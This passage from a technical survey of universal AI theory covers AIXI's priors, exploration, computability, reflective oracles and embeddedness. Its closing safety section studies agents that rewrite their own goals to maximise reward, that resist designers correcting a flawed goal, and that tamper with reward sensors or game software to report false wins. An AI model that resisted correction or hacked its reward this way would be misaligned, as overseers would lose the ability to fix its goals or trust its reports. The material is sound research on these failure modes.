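*From AGI to ASI* describes the same behaviour more favourably, saying that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough. The two descriptions are compatible, because stopping is the best choice on average over the agent's beliefs but a permanent mistake in some environments the agent considered unlikely.

### The dogmatic prior

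Orseau's agent explores for a while and then stops. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI may never explore if it has an unlucky prior.

Suppose an agent follows some policy that earns 0.3 per step. It gives a probability of 90% to the hypothesis that any deviation from this policy leads to a reward of 0 forever, and 10% to the hypothesis that deviating earns 1 per step. Deviating is then worth

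$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1 ,$$

which is less than 0.3, so the agent sticks to its policy. Next step it has another 0.3 and the same choice. Both hypotheses predicted that 0.3, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities at 90% and 10%. They will still be there after a billion steps. The agent could earn more than three times as much, and nothing it sees will ever tell it so.

Leike and Hutter proved that one can do this to AIXI with any computable policy. Start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and pick a small number $\varepsilon$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and pays nothing forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

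$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so their shares of the total weight stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A deviation earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects the policy to earn more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares are about 91% and 9%, close to the example above. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

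The dogmatic prior is a proper universal prior. It still gives every computable environment a positive weight, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ a program for the original universal Turing machine needs only four extra bits to run on the new one. Such a change would hardly matter for pure prediction, where switching machines adds at most a fixed number of errors to Solomonoff's method, because the predictor's guesses don't affect the data it receives. But an agent's data depend on its actions, so a biased prior can keep the agent from taking the actions that would correct the bias.

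A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly even in simple environments. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then averages a reward of 1/3 per step forever, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm that gives some reward. The threat of hell only affects an agent that looks ahead, though. With a horizon of one step, AIXI predicts well under any universal prior because it ignores later rewards.

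Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior", under which an agent with a fixed lifetime considers all policies equally good. Leike's thesis adds a "Gödel prior" against AIXI*tl*, the computable variant, which only runs programs when it can prove that they don't overestimate their expected reward. This prior uses a universal machine that would produce absurd values if standard arithmetic contained a contradiction. Standard arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* can't verify any program and therefore runs none.

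All of these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. But nobody has managed to define a natural machine to use instead. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring the machine to be easy to translate to and from a reference machine would still leave the choice of reference machine open.

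### What this does to the older guarantees

AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score only if the score and the agent use the same prior. If the priors differ, AIXI's score can be almost anything. Giving AIXI a dogmatic prior while keeping the score's prior fixed can bring its score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Changing only the score's prior can also give AIXI a low score. For example, that prior can put 99% of its weight on an environment that gives the minimum reward forever after AIXI's first action and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of the score's prior.

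Hutter had also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well in all of them.

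Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. That seems right for the class of all computable environments, but AIXI can still do well in smaller classes. Hutter had proved that the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable, provided that its horizon keeps growing. The growing horizon eventually gives the agent time to explore the whole environment and still collect most of the reward. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent acting suboptimally even in these environments.

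### Agents that explore more

The obvious fix is to make the agent explore even when exploring is not optimal by AIXI's calculation. The group and its collaborators found several ways to do this.

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents ignore reward and try to learn as much as possible. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two kinds. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict. This works in a deterministic world, but if there is random noise, the agent could watch coin tosses forever. An information-seeking agent looks for observations that it expects to change its beliefs, so once it knows that a coin is fair, it has no reason to watch another toss. In the 90%/10% example, the information-seeking agent deviates at once, because one deviation would settle which hypothesis is true, for an expected gain of about 0.47 bits,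 while obeying would gain nothing. Such agents learn the consequences of actions they don't normally take, which AIXI generally doesn't.

Lattimore combined the two in his 2013 thesis. His agent, BayesExp, calculates how much it could still learn. If that is above a threshold, it explores for one full horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls slowly towards zero. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount to learn in total, so BayesExp explores less and less often, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon doesn't grow too fast.

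Sunehag and Hutter used optimism instead, in work that culminated in a 2015 paper. Their agent picks the most favourable environment that still fits its history and acts as if it were true. This works in a finite class of deterministic environments because the agent either gets the reward it predicted, in which case no policy could have done better, or rules out at least one environment. With 100 candidates, its prediction can fail at most 99 times. However, Cohen and colleagues note that optimism gives weak asymptotic optimality only in a restricted set of environments.

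Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn environment at a time, comes closest to a general solution. The agent makes a new draw after each effective horizon. In the dogmatic example it draws the 10% hypothesis about once in ten tries, so after ten horizons or so it will probably have deviated and found the higher reward. A bad prior slows this agent down but can't silence a hypothesis forever. Leike and colleagues proved that in every environment of a countable class, which may include all computable ones,

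$$\mathbf{E}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^{\pi}_\mu(h_t)\right] \;\to\; 0 ,$$

where $\pi$ is the Thompson sampling policy. This is convergence in mean. Large mistakes may go on forever, but their probability at any given step approaches zero.

Intuitively, if the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it earns less than predicted, and that environment loses weight. If it draws one that predicts too little, it may learn nothing that time. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent eventually draws it or something similar and earns more than the pessimistic environments predicted, and those lose weight. In random environments, luck also affects rewards, which makes this reasoning less clear-cut, and Leike and colleagues needed a different proof.

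Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In one counterexample, a prize may appear at some unknown time two steps away from a place that pays 1/2, so the agent has to keep checking. After one step it would usually do better to turn back, but it has committed to the environment it drew and walks on. With a discount rate of 0.9, it loses 0.045 in value on each trip, and it never stops making these trips. Leike and colleagues left open whether the agent is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues later describe Leike and colleagues' result as weak asymptotic optimality.

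Strong asymptotic optimality is possible for agents that act partly at random. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof relied on a fixed step $T$ after which the policy never again makes a long run of "down". Nobody can build an environment around such a step if chance decides when the agent explores. The probability of exploring at any given step can also become tiny, which makes the expected loss tiny, while long runs of exploration still happen occasionally. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from expeditions of different lengths. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded.

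### Mistakes the agent can recover from

An agent can be asymptotically optimal despite any mistakes it has already made, but its regret includes losses from the first step onward. In general environments no agent can guarantee low regret, because one early mistake may reduce its reward by a fixed amount per step forever.

Leike and colleagues therefore asked in which environments an asymptotically optimal agent also has low regret. Their condition is recoverability. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until step $t$ and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if the value lost from step $t$ onward because of this bad start shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. In a recoverable environment with well-behaved discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's regret grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

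Whether an environment counts as recoverable depends on both the environment and the discounting. Suppose recovering from any mistake takes 100 steps without reward. With a constant discount rate of 0.95, those steps account for 99.4% of the total weight on future rewards, whatever the agent's age, so the environment doesn't count as recoverable. Leike and colleagues suggest the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, which make the agent more patient with age. The same 100 steps then account for 39% of the total weight at step 10,000, about 5% at step one million and 0.5% at step 100 million.

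### The danger of trying everything

In the dogma example, the agents that explore more all eventually deviate. If the 90% hypothesis is true, they then never receive any reward again. Leike and Hutter had already worried in 2015 that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem that formalized this concern.

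They first prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often, if the occasion for it keeps coming back. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only finitely often. Then there is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but where carrying out the plan one more time leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that has stopped trying the plan would fail in that environment, but strong asymptotic optimality requires it to succeed in every computable environment.

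Some of those plans may destroy it. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has at most about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It is certain to be destroyed eventually unless it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability "incapacitated", because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its freedom to reach that state. They assume that the true environment has no "heaven" in which reward stays close to the maximum forever, but the conclusion holds for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq without this assumption. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly optimal agents in general.

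One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he thought flying unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

This makes AIXI's failure easier to defend. Cohen and colleagues write that, given their result, it seems reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. The theorem also suggests that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in a dangerous world, though it looked natural in 2011. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was.

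They propose an alternative agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. It hands control to a mentor, who might be a human, more often when it expects to learn more by doing so. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. This is a much weaker guarantee, since Mentee may never discover something valuable if the mentor never tries it.

### A universal agent without a model of the world

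Every agent described so far has a model of its environment and plans with it. Many practical reinforcement learning programs have no such model and learn directly which actions tend to bring reward. Everitt, Catt and Hutter had all pointed out the open problem of whether a model-free agent like this could be optimal in general environments. Kim and Lee solved it in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). They work at KAIST in South Korea and didn't belong to the Canberra group.

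For each possible action, their agent, AIQI, predicts how much discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. Like AIXI, it uses a Bayesian mixture, but the hypotheses in the mixture are rules for predicting reward totals. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

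The agent can't know how much reward it collected over the $H$ steps after an action until those steps are over. Kim and Lee therefore write these totals into the history only at every $N$-th step, with $N$ at least as large as $H$, and keep $N$ separate predictors so that one is always ready.

It isn't obvious that this leads to good behaviour, because the agent only learns what its actions are worth given its own current habits. The proof starts from the fact that the agent sometimes acts at random. Every short sequence of actions therefore keeps a positive probability, so the agent's predictions also become accurate for actions it rarely takes. Once they are accurate, no single change of action can improve the agent's value by much at any point. Kim and Lee show that the total shortfall is at most a discounted sum of these small one-step shortfalls, plus a remainder they can make as small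 as they like.

Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's value eventually stays within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount rate of 0.95, their conditions allow one random action in 2,000, totals over 149 steps, and an entry in the history every 226 steps. The same method repairs a proof about Self-AIXI, an agent introduced by Catt and colleagues in 2023, which predicts its own actions as well as its environment. Kim and Lee replace a hard-to-justify assumption in the original proof with a little random exploration.

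AIQI needs its own assumption, called a grain of truth. Its hypotheses must include the correct rule for predicting its rewards, but those rewards depend on how the agent behaves, which depends on its hypotheses. Classes of hypotheses that meet this circular requirement exist, but they aren't easy to construct. AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching another agent. From a record of that agent's life, it learns what each action was worth given that agent's habits, which may be a poor guide to what is best. Because AIQI never stops taking random actions, Cohen and colleagues' argument also applies to it. If a fixed sequence of actions would destroy it and the opportunity keeps returning, it will eventually carry out that sequence by chance.

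### Finite time

None of these guarantees specifies when the agent will start acting well, so an agent can behave terribly for its first trillion steps and still be asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that this fits badly with discounting. The theorems only concern what happens in the limit, which a discounting agent cares about least when it starts out. At a discount rate of 0.99, everything after step 2,000 makes up about two billionths of the value the agent initially assigns to its life.

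For ordinary Markov decision processes, researchers can do better with sample-complexity bounds. Such a bound limits the number of steps at which the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum, and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The 2012 bound by Lattimore and Hutter is, up to constants and smaller factors,

$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^3}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta} ,$$

where $T$ is the number of possible transitions between states. With 1,000 transitions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the fraction comes to 100 million steps. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 multiplies it by a thousand. These are large numbers for a small world, but they are worst cases, and they are at least numbers.

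Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy of 2011, which takes bursts of random actions, illustrates the general case. Suppose a better reward requires one particular sequence of 20 actions, with two choices at each step, and the agent can find it only by chance. The agent needs about a million random actions. By step $n$ the policy has taken roughly $(\log n)^2/2$ of them, so it should succeed around a step number with more than 600 digits.

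Thompson sampling is far more efficient than that, but it can still do much worse than a plain Bayesian agent over a limited time. Leike and colleagues imagine a row of slot machines in which the first pays slightly less than 1, an unknown one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the first machine pays 0.99 and there are 1,000 others and 1,000 rounds, the Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and earns 10 less than the maximum possible. Thompson sampling searches for the machine that pays 1 and earns about 500 less than the maximum.

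## Theorems on computability and on agents that must predict each other

No computer can run AIXI, but some problems are much more uncomputable than others. *On the Computability of AIXI*, by Leike and Hutter, works out how uncomputable AIXI is. The result also matters for worlds with several agents, because AIXI is harder to compute than anything in its own prior and so has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI.

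### How far AIXI is from computable

Computer scientists rank problems on a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy. Computable problems are at the bottom, and a program can answer them correctly and then stop. Limit-computable problems are above them. A program for one of these may revise its answer many times before it settles on the right one, and it gives no signal that it has finished.

Whether a given program ever halts is limit-computable. One can run the program and answer "no" until it halts, then switch to "yes". The answer changes at most once and is right in the end, although running the program can never confirm a "no". Whether a program halts on every possible input is a harder question and is not limit-computable.

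Each level also corresponds to an imaginary device. A halting oracle determines whether any ordinary program halts, and a computer with one could solve exactly the limit-computable problems. The next level needs a stronger oracle, which determines whether programs that use a halting oracle halt, and the levels go on forever.

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ordinary computer can then get closer to it by running longer. A computer can't do this for an ideal above that level, so such an ideal would be useless as a guide to practical research.

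They prove that AIXI is not computable by assuming that it is. A computable environment could then run AIXI's program and give no reward until the agent deviates from it, then a reward of 1 forever, much like the environment that defeats any computable deterministic policy. AIXI never deviates from its own program, so it learns to expect no reward from following it. But the true environment always keeps at least its starting weight, say 0.001, so deviating is always worth at least 0.001. Once AIXI expects less than that from its usual policy, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption.

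By default AIXI isn't limit computable either, partly because two actions can tie. A program can only estimate each action's value, and if two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates may forever alternate in which one they rank higher. A program that changes its choice only when another action looks better by some small margin will eventually stop changing it, because the estimates converge.

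The other reason is that some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing observations, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited lifetime counted only the rewards in futures that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further reward, an agent using this definition chooses the 0.01. The definition also makes values harder to compute, since deciding whether a world goes on forever is much like deciding whether a program halts on every input. Leike and Hutter changed the definition to count every reward the agent receives.

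The table gives the number of oracle levels that they proved to be enough. Zero means computable and one means limit computable.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a chosen margin |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, revised definition | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| Optimal agent for a known computable environment | 1 | 0 |

Under the revised definition, AIXI is limit computable within any chosen margin. The margin can shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent gives up very little. Under the original definition, even approximate AIXI is not limit computable for some universal Turing machines. Leike and Hutter did not show that the exact revised version needs two levels. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

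### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players who repeatedly play the same game learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. They called this weight a grain of truth. The players then approach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone.

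Priors that meet this condition are surprisingly hard to find. In one example, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. Both players consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best plan is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then defect. That plan is one of the strategies they consider, so the players have a grain of truth. But if they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best plan is no longer one of those strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

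AIXI has the same problem on a larger scale. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If both players are AIXI agents, each has to predict the other. Player 1's simulation of player 2 would have to contain a simulation of player 1, which would have to contain another simulation of player 2, and so on without end. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where a man tries to guess which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent thinks he thinks.

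Perfect prediction would not help, because if player 1 knew that player 2 would show heads, it would show heads too, and player 2 should then have shown tails. The only stable outcome in a single round is for both to choose at random with equal odds, but a Bayesian agent has no reason to randomize unless heads and tails look exactly equally good.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding the missing agent to the prior creates a loop. If player 2's prior grows to include player 1's policy, player 2's best policy changes, and player 1's prior may not include the new one. Enlarging player 1's prior to include it then changes player 1's policy. A halting oracle doesn't help either, because it makes both the agent and its hypotheses harder to compute, and the agent remains harder to compute than its hypotheses.

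### Reflective oracles

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano got around this problem in 2015 with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The program may toss coins, so its output can be random. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

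Without this last rule, a program could contradict the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, and also if it always answered no. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed. No other odds would work. If the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, for example, the program would output 1 only 40% of the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time.

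Some programs may also run forever without any output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. Between them it can switch from yes to no anywhere. If it switches at 0.4, it treats the program as if it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This way, every program's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. Other programs can estimate these probabilities by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and 20 questions to the oracle are enough to get within about one in a million.

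Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. A mixture of all these hypotheses is again such a program. To choose between left and right, the agent uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right}) + 1\right]$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.5 the probability is 0.6, so the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. Ties are therefore no longer an obstacle, and the agent is itself a program with access to the oracle. It sits at the same level as its hypotheses, so they can include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind.

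Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions to the oracle and builds a table of approximate answers. At stage $k$, the table covers the first $k$ questions. The procedure runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps and checks that their outputs don't contradict the table. If it can't extend the table consistently, it goes back and changes earlier entries. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the procedure returns to it only finitely often, and the answers converge.

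### Convergence to equilibrium

The main result of 2016 is for agents that know neither the game nor the other players. If all of them use Thompson sampling over this class of environments, the probability that a given agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and in any computable game. The game can be competitive or cooperative and need not repeat.

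Plain Bayesian agents can fail in the same setting. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing it. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. Player 2 could win them all by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern. Neither ever tries anything else, because both have dogmatic priors.

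The Thompson sampling result has limits too. The agents don't learn how the others would respond in situations that never come up, so their behaviour there may be far from optimal. Like the single-agent theorem behind it, the result doesn't establish how long convergence takes. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone, as when both players in the prisoner's dilemma defect forever.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues suggested that reflective oracles would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for plain Bayesian players in a known repeated game, but they did not construct the strategies or prove this. Wyeth and colleagues did both in 2025. They also showed that the players needn't know that the others are Bayesian, although Leike and colleagues had thought this knowledge necessary. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails with almost equal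 odds, without any added exploration.

This seems to conflict with earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can have all of a certain set of natural properties. One of these roughly requires a matching deterministic strategy for every random one, and the reflective class lacks it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if you add small random amounts to the payoffs in matching pennies, exact ties almost never happen, so rational players don't randomize and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it can't include every possible adjustment to the payoffs, and that the oracle's freedom with unfinished programs is enough to make the two sides exactly equal in value. The players' indifference then comes partly from the oracle.

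All the players also have to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### The objection that AIXI stands outside its world

Even an agent that can model its equals might not treat itself as part of the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. A real AI system runs on computers inside the world, so a power cut can stop it and a programmer can rewrite it.

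The grain of truth paper gives only a partial answer. It includes a version of Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions, and uses a reflective oracle to ensure that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers. Catt and colleagues had assumed this without constructing such a set of policies. But Self-AIXI has separate models of itself and its environment, so it still doesn't treat itself as part of the world.

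Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct fix, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole history, predicting actions and observations as a single sequence. They found that it can fail even in a very simple environment, where the reward is 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards so far shrinks towards zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI gives them stays above a fixed positive number. Joint AIXI weights each hypothesis partly by how well it predicts the agent's own actions, so a hypothesis that predicts the rewards correctly can still lose weight. The proof relies on a theorem about prediction that Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published in 2011.

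Rescaling Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol partly fixes the problem. They can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop. Making them add up to 1, for example by changing 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.25, lets the predictor learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments. They also point out that joint AIXI might never choose the harmful action sequences. The paper therefore makes one part of the objection precise but leaves open how joint AIXI would behave in practice.

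*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle avoids this failure. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum considers a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is in the predictor's class. If the rule takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor's total loss over the infinite sequence exceeds the hypothesis's by at most 20 bits plus a constant. The two make the same forecasts for the odd bits, so the entire difference comes from the even ones, and the predictor must eventually get those right with near certainty. A similar guarantee holds for rules that only give probabilities. The result doesn't extend from prediction to choosing actions.

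Wyeth and Hutter favour AIXI with a reflective oracle as an answer to the objection. They think its main weakness is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. They are less convinced by an older proposal from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. This proposal seems to capture every aspect of the problem, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

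*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter wrote with researchers at Google, goes further in including the agent in its own model. The agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each of which predicts both its actions and its observations. The agent's own choices can then be evidence about other agents. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma above once, against a player that makes the same choice with probability $q$. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q + 4(1-q)$, so cooperating is better if $q$ is above 2/3. Against an exact copy, the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

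This reasoning is controversial. An agent that counts only what its choice causes would defect even against a copy, because it can't influence the copy's move and defecting earns 1 more whichever move the copy makes. Hutter and his co-authors instead have agents estimate what tends to follow an action, partly because this makes cooperation possible and partly because current AI models do the same. They prove that a simplicity prior always builds in some of this similarity, since a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. They also prove that if the agents have a grain of truth, each ends up with a nearly optimal policy given its own beliefs. To provide the grain of truth, they use either a reflective oracle or a new device, a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can consult.

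This answers much of the objection, because the agent now has beliefs about itself as part of the world. But when the ideal version of the agent plans, it replaces its predictions of its own actions at every future step with the policy it is considering, so it still plans as if nothing in the world could rewrite its policy.

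## Formal work on the safety of universal agents

An agent that runs on a computer inside the world may find a way to change its own program. In May 2016, a paper by four members of the Canberra group examined whether such an agent would have an incentive to do so. It was one of several papers that year that applied the theory of universal AI to safety.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

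Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way.

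In their model, one part of every action affects the world and the other sets the agent's goal for the next step. A goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with "return 1", which rates every situation as perfect.

Suppose good play earns an average of 0.3 per move by the original goal, and the discount rate is 0.9, so that playing on is worth 3 in total. After the command, the agent no longer cares which moves it makes, and careless play earns only 0.05 per move by the original goal. Whether the agent types the command depends on how its designers defined value:

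| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act | Keeping the goal | Changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | as now | 3 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | as now | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | its present goal | as its new goal dictates | 3 | 0.75 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal to one that gives everything the maximum score of 1. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep getting that score. The ignorant agent doesn't predict that a new goal would change its behaviour, so it is indifferent to the change and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would act badly by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that however a realistic agent modifies itself, its actions remain optimal by its original goal.

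Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changed itself only if the change was a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, and so rules out harmful changes by any optimal agent of this type. It assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and that they affect the world's responses only through the agent's actions.

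The theorem is less reassuring if the original goal is wrong, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct the goal. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may also prefer to freeze the version it has. Agents that do well in general environments explore more than their own expected reward justifies, so a realistic agent may remove that part of its program. Everitt and colleagues raise all three problems. They also point out that their chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened.

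### Rewards that can't be trusted

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the problem of an agent observing a reward that differs from the true reward its designers had in mind. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing video game scored well by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race. In another, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter worked on the paper in Canberra, and Victoria Krakovna, Orseau and Legg worked on it at DeepMind. They used Markov decision processes instead of whole histories, so the results are closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than most of the group's theory.

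Without further assumptions, the problem has no solution. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent must then behave the same way in both worlds, so if its true reward averages 0.8 in one, it averages 0.2 in the other. No agent's worst-case regret can therefore be less than half that of the worst possible agent. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the shower reward is genuine and the cake reward is corrupt.

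Mild assumptions are not enough to fix this. Even if only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common, an ordinary reward maximizer can fail almost completely. More surprisingly, so can a Bayesian agent that is designed to maximize the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. With ten states, two of which may be corrupt, both agents can lose 0.9 per step forever. Once the agent has seen every state, it settles on the one it ranks highest. That state has the lowest true reward in some world consistent with everything the agent has seen, and the agent cannot find out whether it is in that world.

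An ordinary learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reading against one taken elsewhere. Suppose two states have true rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If the agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), and only (1, 0) is ruled out. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from either state, and sees (0, 1) each time, then (0, 1) must be correct, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

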